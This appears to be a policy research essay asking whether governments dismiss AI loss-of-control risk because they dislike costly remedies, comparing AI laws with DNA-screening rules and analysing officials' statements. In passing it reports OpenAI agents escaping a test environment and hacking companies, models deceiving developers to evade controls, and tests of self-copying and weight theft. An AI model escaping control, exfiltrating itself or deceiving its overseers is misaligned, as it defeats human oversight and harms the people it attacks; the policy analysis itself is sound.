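Jin's finding about compulsory training is a reason to take one more precaution. If the halt makes some people resentful and persuades others that the danger must be grave, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers could tell everyone how likely the panel thinks the danger is, so that participants don't infer the scientists' level of worry from the proposed remedy. But this would pull participants' own estimates towards the panel's figure and leave less room for the remedy to change them, so it would be safer to give the figure to only half of each group. Detecting the same effect within each half would then require twice as many people.

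## Whether remedies for loss of control cost the industry more than remedies for misuse

The case for solution aversion depends on remedies for loss of control costing AI companies far more than remedies for misuse. If some remedies for misuse are just as expensive, we would expect officials who dislike costly rules to resist those too. And if loss of control has cheap remedies, an official can accept warnings about it without having to support costly rules.

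| Threat | Low cost to AI developers | High cost to AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Screening orders for synthetic DNA; checking who the customers are | Limits on releasing model weights; liability for attacks that users carry out |
| Loss of control | Published safety plans; tests before release; incident reports; the ability to shut down models that a company runs itself | Licences that a regulator can refuse; caps on computing power; a moratorium |

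Many of these remedies could go in either row. A cap on computing power would also delay models that help people make weapons, and incident reports can cover attacks by users as well as escapes by models.

The cost of a remedy depends heavily on its details and on the company's business. A test before release costs a large company little if it only has to publish the result. If a regulator can forbid the release of a model that fails, the same test could cost the company most of what it spent on training. A company that keeps its models on its own servers can shut them down, and it loses nothing if a law forbids publishing weights. The same law would end the main activity of a company that gives its weights away, and that company can't recall the copies it has already released.

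Costs can differ enormously between the columns. Suppose a company has revenue of $20 billion a year and expects new models to double it within a year. A one-year halt that kept revenue flat would cost it up to $20 billion in sales, minus whatever it saved on training. Employing ten people at $400,000 each to write safety plans and incident reports would cost $4 million. These numbers are invented, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, whether the law requires reports or a halt matters far more to the company than which threat the law mentions.

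Someone who wants to release a virus needs physical materials, so other industries can stop him. An AI system that escapes control may need only computers. Cloud providers could help by checking who rents large amounts of computing power, but most remedies for loss of control apply to the developer. The assumption behind solution aversion, that remedies for loss of control cost the industry more than remedies for misuse, is partly right, because AI companies pay nothing for the best-known cheap remedy for misuse.

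### DNA screening took twenty years without much opposition

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to make DNA screening compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too. The AI executives asked for a rule that other companies would have to follow, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would react to a misuse rule that was costly to their own companies.

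The DNA companies' support is more surprising, because industries seldom favour requirements on themselves, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) remark in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. But many DNA companies already screen orders, and they compete with others that don't. Beal and Alexanian, in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that screening may lose a company customers who prefer faster delivery and fewer questions. A law would require its rivals to screen too.

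Screening orders for dangerous sequences costs fairly little. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who favour a mandate, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. The benefits depend on how many attacks screening would prevent, which is very hard to know. The cost is easier to check. Software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and if there is a match, an employee checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it.

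In *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas and colleagues measured the cost of these customer checks using 41 customer profiles. A check by hand cost $14.04, about a quarter of an hour of an employee's time, and a check with AI assistance cost $1.18. At those rates, a supplier with 10,000 such customers a year would spend about $140,000 by hand or $12,000 with AI.

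Low cost and industry support have not been enough to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. In 2006 a DNA company sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, and a federal advisory board recommended paying attention to the point at which companies fill such orders. For most of the next two decades, the American government offered only voluntary guidance. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but President Trump withdrew the executive order behind that policy. His May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the policy.

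The new U.S. policy on DNA screening took 18 months. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued it on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

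The policy doesn't apply to privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, and a similar House bill would extend screening to the whole market, but Congress had passed neither by mid-November.

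California has gone further than the federal government. Assembly Bill 1864, listed among the new laws in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), will require companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines in the state to screen orders and customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), lists Anthropic among the supporters and records no opposition. The Assembly had passed the bill 78 to 0. The analysis gives the maximum penalty as $1,000 a day, while CalMatters' *AB 1864* gives $5,000, which would still total only about $1.8 million a year.

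As of December 2026, no law requires screening nationwide. A California law will make it compulsory from January 2027 at the earliest, and it will become a condition of federal research funding. Progress elsewhere has also been slow. Mehta and Hopkins report that Britain relies on voluntary guidance, that the European Union expects to adopt a mandate in 2027, and that New Zealand's bill stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

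The usual explanations for the American delay don't involve doubt that bioweapons are dangerous. Mehta and Hopkins blame gridlock in Congress, disputes over jurisdiction, and cuts to staff and budgets at the health department. Beal and Alexanian say that agencies hesitate to enforce screening without an agreed standard because they fear stifling innovation or helping large companies shape the rules in their own favor. Since governments can delay a cheap remedy for twenty years even when they accept the threat, a five-year delay over loss of control would be poor evidence, on its own, of solution aversion.

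Screening may also become less effective. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the November policy, quotes the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's warning that an attacker could buy many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, argue that screening only gene-length sequences is not enough given new methods of assembling DNA, and that AI agents may help people evade current checks. They work for a funder that has long championed screening, and they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust. If screening became less effective, governments would depend more on restricting the AI models themselves, and remedies for misuse would cost AI companies much more than they do now.

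### California's two attempts at a frontier AI law

People often cite Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, as a misuse bill that the industry fought anyway. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from models acting with little human oversight. Developers had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

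The bill's penalties were large but not ruinous. For a first violation, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The ban on risky releases could have cost far more, because a company might have had to withhold a finished model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic objected to an early version, but said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

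SB 1047 isn't a clean example of a remedy for misuse, though, because a California Assembly committee's analysis justified the bill partly by warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", and the shutdown requirement makes most sense for that threat. So the opposition to SB 1047 can't show by itself that companies fight costly remedies for misuse as hard as costly ones for loss of control.

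Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting to its remedy. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would have applied strict standards based on a model's size, without properly considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model could cause such an incident by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

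The duties are much lighter, and the full set applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of risk assessments when releasing a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

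None of these duties lets the state forbid a release. According to the act's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the extra cost for them is probably small. If a company with just over $500 million in revenue paid ten people $400,000 each to do this work, it would spend about 0.8% of its revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but some trade groups and investors opposed it.

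Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that simplified the disclosures, gave smaller developers a less demanding report, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In the final text, the loss-of-control clause requires a report only if losing control of a model causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two companies apparently injured nobody, so that clause would not cover the escape. OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if another clause applied, such as the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

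The contrast between the two bills suggests that heavy duties, rather than the mention of loss of control, caused most of the resistance. But the duties were not the only thing that changed. After the veto, an expert report that Newsom had commissioned recommended transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead. AI had also improved, which helped persuade Dean Ball to support SB 53 after opposing SB 1047.

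### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The bill covered harm from weapons and from serious crimes committed by models acting on their own, if it caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state could fine a company up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

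Technology companies and investors lobbied against New York's act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with terms close to SB 53's and to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, the new terms refer to models evading control. The revised law was therefore more explicit about loss of control and cheaper to obey, and companies found it easier to accept. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

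Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, had also introduced a New York bill to require DNA screening, which Mehta and Hopkins list among American policies. In November 2025 a super PAC funded by AI investors announced a campaign against Bores, citing the RAISE Act. The screening bill doesn't seem to have provoked a similar response. This comparison holds the politician constant, but the bills differ in both the threat they address and the cost they impose, so we can't tell from it which of the two the investors objected to.

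The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would cost developers more than any of these laws. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced models for dangers including loss of control and adversaries using the models as weapons. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over information about their models on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

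Congress has not passed the bill, but this is weak evidence of resistance to a costly remedy for loss of control. Congress has not passed the Senate bill on DNA screening either, though that bill also has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, its remedy is cheap, and both the AI companies and the DNA companies want a law of this kind. Most bills in Congress fail whatever the industry thinks of them, so we can infer little from a bill's failure about the role of either the threat or the cost.

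The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess these risks before releasing their most capable models, to let outside evaluators test the models in many cases, and to report serious incidents. They set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The European Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine companies that break the act's rules on general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

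OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the provisions on loss of control, and objected to the rules on copyright. So at least for xAI, the costly part of the code was the copyright rules, which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The other signatures are harder to interpret, because a company that declined to sign would still have had to obey the Act.

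### Which predicts resistance better

| Measure | Threats it covers | Does it forbid risky releases? | Companies' response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Misuse and harm by autonomous models | Yes | Strong opposition from several leading developers | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Misuse and loss of control | No | Mixed | Law |
| RAISE Act, first version | Misuse and harm by autonomous models | Yes | Strong opposition | Replaced |
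| RAISE Act, amended | Misuse and loss of control | No | Milder | Signed, in effect from 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Misuse and loss of control | Yes, without federal testing | Hard to judge | Not passed |
| EU code | Misuse and loss of control | Only by the company's own criteria | Most leading developers signed | In use |
| California's DNA screening law | Misuse | No | No recorded opposition in committee | Signed, not yet in effect |

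Among these measures, the cost to companies predicts their resistance better than the kind of risk addressed. Companies fought hardest against the two measures that would have forbidden risky releases, and tolerated several that mention loss of control but mostly require paperwork. Laws that mention loss of control can evidently pass when they require little of companies.

The decisions of a single official, Newsom, point to the same conclusion. He vetoed a DNA screening bill in 2021 and signed another in 2026, and both dealt only with misuse. He also vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which both dealt with AI acting on its own as well as misuse. He therefore rejected one of the two bills in each group.

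The cost to AI companies doesn't explain all four decisions, because the 2021 bill would have cost them nothing. In objections quoted in the Senate committee's analysis, Newsom called the bill's plan to charge companies fees before the programme existed unworkable, and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. The 2026 law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, which a California Legislature analysis estimates will cost the state $1.2 million in the first year and $2.3 million a year after that. A governor may care as much about who pays for a regulator as about the burden on industry.

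Complaints about patchworks of state rules are also common whatever the threat. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article in The Scientist that supports compulsory DNA screening, calls for a single federal standard because state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. In September 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a similar complaint about two California laws that set standards for AI auditors without singling out either threat. OpenAI supported both laws. An official who objects to a patchwork of AI laws may therefore be sincere.

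A handful of laws can't establish much more than this. Among the four American measures in the table on which companies' reactions are easiest to classify (SB 1047, SB 53, the first version of the RAISE Act and the DNA law), the two that would have forbidden risky releases were also the two that met strong opposition. Even if the release ban made no difference, that match would occur by chance one time in six. The measures aren't independent either, since Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the defeat of SB 1047, and many of the same companies lobbied in both California and New York. Legislators also soften bills that they expect companies to fight, so the laws that pass were partly designed to avoid resistance.

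The bigger problem is that none of these measures imposes heavy costs on AI developers because of misuse alone. A ban on releasing the weights of models that can help make a biological weapon would come closest. Supporters of open-weight models already campaign against such restrictions, which suggests that companies would also resist an expensive remedy for misuse. If opposition depends on cost, a legislature that took up such a ban would face fierce opposition from companies that publish their weights and very little from those that don't. If both groups accepted the ban because they found bioweapons a more convincing danger than runaway AI, the type of threat would matter more than these laws suggest.

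## Whether governments disbelieve the risk or refuse the remedy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that he agreed with the bill's sponsor that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He refused the remedy but accepted at least some of the danger. Solution aversion predicts instead that officials who dislike measures to slow AI development will doubt the danger itself. Checking this requires recording an official's view of loss of control separately from their view of slowing frontier development, which gives four possible stances.

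| | Accepts slowing measures | Refuses slowing measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk | Wants to slow AI because it may escape human control | Takes the danger seriously, but thinks a slowdown would cost too much or fail |
| Doubts the risk | Wants to slow AI for another reason, such as jobs or electricity bills | Thinks the danger is far-fetched and opposes a slowdown |

An official can be showing solution aversion only if they both doubt the risk and refuse a slowdown, and even then the doubt may have come first. The most useful evidence would be a case in which an official spoke of the danger as real, heard a serious proposal to slow AI development, and then stopped believing in the danger.

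In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA sorts policymakers into four stages. They first know that serious people are worried, then become convinced of the risk, then push for safety, and finally push for it even when they lose something by it. This sequence assumes that belief leads to action, so it doesn't distinguish a minister who is fully convinced but thinks a slowdown would be a mistake from one who is equally convinced but hasn't got round to acting.

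### Statements before 2025

The first prominent call for a slowdown, the open letter of March 2023, did not make governments noticeably more dismissive of the risk. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction that September. In a speech in October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", but that Britain would not rush to regulate. He accepted that the risk existed and declined a costly remedy. A week later, at a summit he hosted, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included both "unintended issues of control" and deliberate misuse among the substantial risks.

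If hearing about a disliked remedy made officials doubt a danger, we would expect them to acknowledge AI's risks less after the letter calling for a pause. But no government seriously considered a pause, so the letter didn't threaten officials much. Kay predicts that denial grows with the threat a remedy poses, and that threat was far greater by September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies backed a slower pace.

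In a February 2024 interview, Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, also called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because there was no real solution, according to The Hill's *Trump*. He was referring to deepfakes. He had seen a fake video of himself endorsing a product and said that something had to be done fast, CoinDesk (2024) reported. This shows that he believed one form of misuse was a danger. In another interview later that year, he mentioned that some people say AI "takes over the human race", but he didn't say whether he agreed.

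### Paris, London and Washington in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might be for the company's benefit.

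Vance clearly refused measures to slow AI, but his view of the risk is harder to determine. He said that not all safety concerns should be dropped, and he didn't argue that AI could never escape control. In a New York Times interview that May, Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He could have disputed the question's premise that the danger was real, but he objected to the remedy instead, as an official who accepts the risk but refuses a slowdown would.

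Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris summit declaration. A British spokesperson complained that the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance made nearly the opposite complaint, that governments worried too much about safety. Classifying the two countries by whether they signed would hide this difference.

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. These all involve people misusing AI. Officials may favour such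 examples because misuse has identifiable culprits whom the police can arrest.

The institute nevertheless went on studying loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves to new computers and keep running there, for instance by renting servers or stealing a model's weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The government was thus still paying people to study the danger, although the February announcement alone suggested that Britain had lost interest in it.

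The British government therefore seems to accept the risk, or at least to think it worth investigating, though it has not adopted measures to slow AI development. In July 2024 ministers promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 they had not introduced a bill. The scientists who design the institute's tests may believe in the danger much more firmly than the ministers who fund them. A minister might also approve £15 million as cheap insurance against something he thinks very unlikely.

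In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording may have excluded loss of control only because nobody had yet demonstrated it outside a laboratory, as one would expect if officials had seen too little evidence of the risk.

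The AI Action Plan, published that July, sorted the dangers in a similar way. It warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and it called for suppliers to federally funded researchers to screen DNA orders. It did not list the escape of AI from human control as a danger in its own right, but it called for research on interpretability and AI control because developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, which makes it hard to rely on in defence. It also told agencies to consider whether a state's AI rules were burdensome before giving it certain funds. The plan thus proposed a targeted measure against misuse and rejected heavier regulation. The research it called for was also a remedy for loss of control that would cost industry little, though the plan justified it by the need for reliable models in defence.

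### The G7, the United Nations and Congress

According to *The current bottleneck*, by mid-2026 G7 ministers had finally named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in their declaration. The declaration did not mention loss of control, and the AI risk the ministers prioritized most was child safety.

The ministers named the kind of danger that has targeted remedies and left out loss of control, which is associated with a slowdown. This fits the pattern that made solution aversion look applicable to AI. But a joint declaration includes only what every government will accept, so one government's refusal could explain the omission even if the other six wanted to mention loss of control. Much the same countries had accepted a reference to "issues of control" at Bletchley in 2023, but the American government had changed since then.

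The United Nations held a Global Dialogue on AI governance that year and invited written submissions. CeSIA searched all 1,534 for particular terms.

| Term | Submissions containing it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| "biorisk" | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes these figures to show that almost nobody talks about the gravest risks. But the figures understate concern about loss of control, because the search matched exact strings. It would have missed a submission that warned of "systems humans cannot shut down". One of the post's readers found that about 7% of the submissions, or a little over 100, raised concerns of that general kind. The head of CeSIA accepted the figure but replied that only around ten discussed human extinction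 or disempowerment.

The search also measures concern about misuse unevenly. "Cyber" will turn up in any document that mentions cybersecurity, even one about protecting a hospital's records, while "biorisk" is specialist jargon that someone worried about bioweapons may never use. So the results don't establish that three times as many organizations worried about loss of control (7%) as about biological attacks (2%), or that far more of them worried about misuse, as the "cyber" count might suggest. The submissions came from civil society, so they are weak evidence about governments. They do show that officials at such a meeting are likely to hear very little about extinction.

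In the United States, the same post counts 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026. It says the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling roughly every five and a half months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, because five members doubling that often for more than three years would become over 700, more than Congress has. Growth from five to 40 takes only three doublings, or one about every 13 months.

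Most of the 40 had only discussed the subject, which someone can do while doubting the risk. According to the post, about three members are willing to push for safety despite some drawbacks, including two Democratic-aligned senators, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, and a Republican, Josh Hawley. Hawley co-sponsored the bill on compulsory federal testing with Blumenthal while his own party's administration was moving in the opposite direction. These three probably accept both the risk and a remedy with drawbacks.

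None of the three senators represents a state where a frontier AI company has its headquarters. Solution aversion would predict this, but it is almost no evidence for solution aversion because few states have such a headquarters. Even if three states did, three senators chosen at random would all come from other states about 83% of the time.

### President Trump from April to November 2026

Trump's remarks in 2026 come closest to a test, because he spoke about AI's dangers both before and after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

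In the spring the Trump administration was taking one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, seriously. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about them a week before Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group of firms, according to *Axios* (2026), a short repost of a CNBC story. A few days after that story, Trump was asked in an interview about banking whether AI could undermine confidence in the banks. He answered "Yeah, probably", and when asked about government safeguards such as a "kill switch", he said "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). In June he signed an order on AI, weeks after backing out of a reportedly stronger one (Fortune, 2026). The head of CeSIA complained that the order's provisions did not cover biological risks or loss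 of control.

Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace on Saturday, September 12. The next day, at a golf tournament in Ireland, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

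On Monday Trump went much further, writing on social media that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities".

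| Date in 2026 | What he was responding to | What he said of the danger | What he said of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Questions about banks and a "kill switch" | AI could "probably" undermine confidence in banks | There should be government safeguards |
| September 13 | A question about slowing or regulating AI | Critics raise "things that won't happen" | Guardrails are possible, but America must keep its lead |
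| September 14 | Company heads' calls for a slowdown and oversight | AI takeover is a hoax | A smart president is enough |
| September 22 | Debate at the United Nations | Nothing specific | No global control, though the government will watch AI closely |
| Early November | A question about accepting AI's risks to stay ahead of China | The risks are manageable | "I don't mind guardrails" |
| November 19 | A summit of Asian and Pacific leaders | AI has "some bad elements" | No "robust regulation" |

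Trump's two denials came on the only two occasions when he was responding directly to calls for a slowdown. When the subject was a kill switch or guardrails, he granted that there were dangers. Solution aversion predicts this pattern. If we exclude the United Nations speech, in which he didn't describe the danger, the two denials would fall on those two occasions by chance one time in ten.

But the danger changed along with the remedy. Trump was talking about banks in April and about machines taking over the world in September. Someone who had always thought bank failures likely and robot takeovers absurd would have said the same things. The two denials also came on consecutive days in response to the same essay, so they are closer to one observation than two. And since Trump had never clearly said that AI might escape human control, there is no earlier belief that the slowdown proposals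 could have changed.

Trump's tone softened in the following two months. At the United Nations on September 22, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI but promised to lead "safely and responsibly", with the Department of Justice watching the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). By early November he was telling CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them, so long as regulation did not let China get far ahead, though it remained unclear how much he would accept (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it,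 according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

He did keep refusing the remedy while his stated belief changed, but the belief changed less than the shift from "hoax" to "bad elements" suggests. He did not say what the bad elements were. They could be deepfakes and hackers, whose existence he had accepted for years, and nothing he said in November withdrew his denial of an AI takeover. His openness to guardrails was not new either, since he had mentioned them in Ireland the day before he called the danger a hoax. He seems to have denied the danger unusually strongly for two days and then returned to his earlier position, rather than steadily changed his mind. The election campaign had also ended by then, so he had one less reason to attack Democrats for stoking fears about AI.

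### Reasons he gave, and reasons others gave for him

Trump asked in one of his posts when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took this as grounds for suspicion, but a warning should ordinarily be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. That objection does not apply if the companies would profit from the rules, as David Sacks argued that November when he said that large laboratories could absorb the costs. But then the rules would not bankrupt them, so the president and his adviser dismissed the same executives for incompatible reasons. Such inconsistency is common when people start from a conclusion and look for support, but it also arises when two people simply disagree.

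Trump was less suspicious of reassurance. On September 14 he telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage. ABC News reports that they agreed there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia would lose orders in a slowdown, so an official who distrusts speakers with a stake in the matter ought to discount Huang's opinion too. Trump's agreement with Huang is some evidence of a bias towards the convenient answer, although he may have trusted Huang for other reasons. Business Standard credits Huang with an outsized role in shaping the administration's AI policy.

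It is less clear what Trump was averse to. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists several things that draw him to AI, including the race with China, a booming stock market, the construction of data centres and power plants, and executives competing for his attention. A slowdown would threaten most of these, so they could contribute to solution aversion. The race with China could also be a reason to refuse a slowdown without doubting the danger. Basu thinks the newest element is personal, because Trump sees the boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

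The other items on Trump's list of hoaxes support that reading. He compared fears about AI to warnings about climate change, which has a remedy that many Republicans dislike. But by Basu's account he also grouped them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Nobody proposed regulating an industry in response to those. Both threatened Trump, so he may deny whatever he sees as an attack on him, whether or not it comes with an unwelcome remedy.

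### Acts that fit badly with the words

On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not specify its powers or any form of oversight. He could have created it to win a race because he is convinced AI is harmless, or to monitor AI because he is privately worried, so the task force is not enough to place him in either row of the table.

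Two other acts are better evidence of the government's view of the remedy than of its view of the risk. ABC News reports that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In November, according to Business Standard, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries, among them Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before exporting advanced chips to customers there. The rule was meant to keep China from using computing power in other countries that runs on American-designed chips. Both measures restrict AI companies or their suppliers, and the chip rule may reduce American manufacturers' sales. An administration opposed in general to restricting the industry would have avoided them. This one seems to object to restraints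 that would slow America as a whole relative to China, or that someone other than the president would control.

If so, a proposal that also slowed China might provoke much less disbelief than a unilateral one. Amodei's September plan included an understanding with China, but Trump called the danger a hoax two days later. He may not have believed that China would agree, or he may have paid attention only to the words "slow down".

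### What a public denial says about private belief

An official who opposes a slowdown has a good reason to deny the danger in public even if he privately believes in it. He can end the discussion by calling the danger a hoax, but if he admits that AI might escape human control and lets companies carry on anyway, people can ask how many lives he is willing to risk.

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks such an official is equally likely to accept or doubt the danger in private. Suppose also that an official who doubts the danger would publicly deny it 90% of the time, and one who accepts it would deny it 60% of the time. After a denial, the observer should think there is only a 60% chance that the official really doubts the danger. After an acknowledgment, the observer should think there is an 80% chance that the official really accepts it. An acknowledgment is usually more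 informative than a denial when it makes the official's position harder to defend.

By this reasoning, Sunak's 2023 warning and Vance's answer about a pause deserve more weight than their brevity suggests, and Trump's posts should be discounted somewhat despite their emphatic tone. An acknowledgment of risk can also be weak evidence of belief. A president who tells a summit that AI has "some bad elements" does not commit himself to anything, and an official who believes that voters are frightened may profess more worry than he feels.

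On the same day as Trump's United Nations speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of AI agents "going rogue" and called for an international framework to manage AI risks. He spoke ten days after Amodei's essay, so the talk of a slowdown evidently hadn't led him to dismiss the danger. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also called for AI regulation, though the remarks Xinhua reported did not mention loss of control. Neither man has a frontier AI company to protect. Their readiness to speak fits solution aversion, but people who run international organizations, or countries that depend on foreign technology, have their own reasons to favour international rules.

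No official in this record clearly affirmed that AI might escape human control and then denied it after somebody proposed slowing AI development. The closest case is the American government, which signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden and called the danger a hoax under President Trump, but those positions came from different administrations, not from one official who changed his mind. Minutes of private meetings would be better evidence, particularly if they showed officials estimating the risk before and after they learned what reducing it would require.
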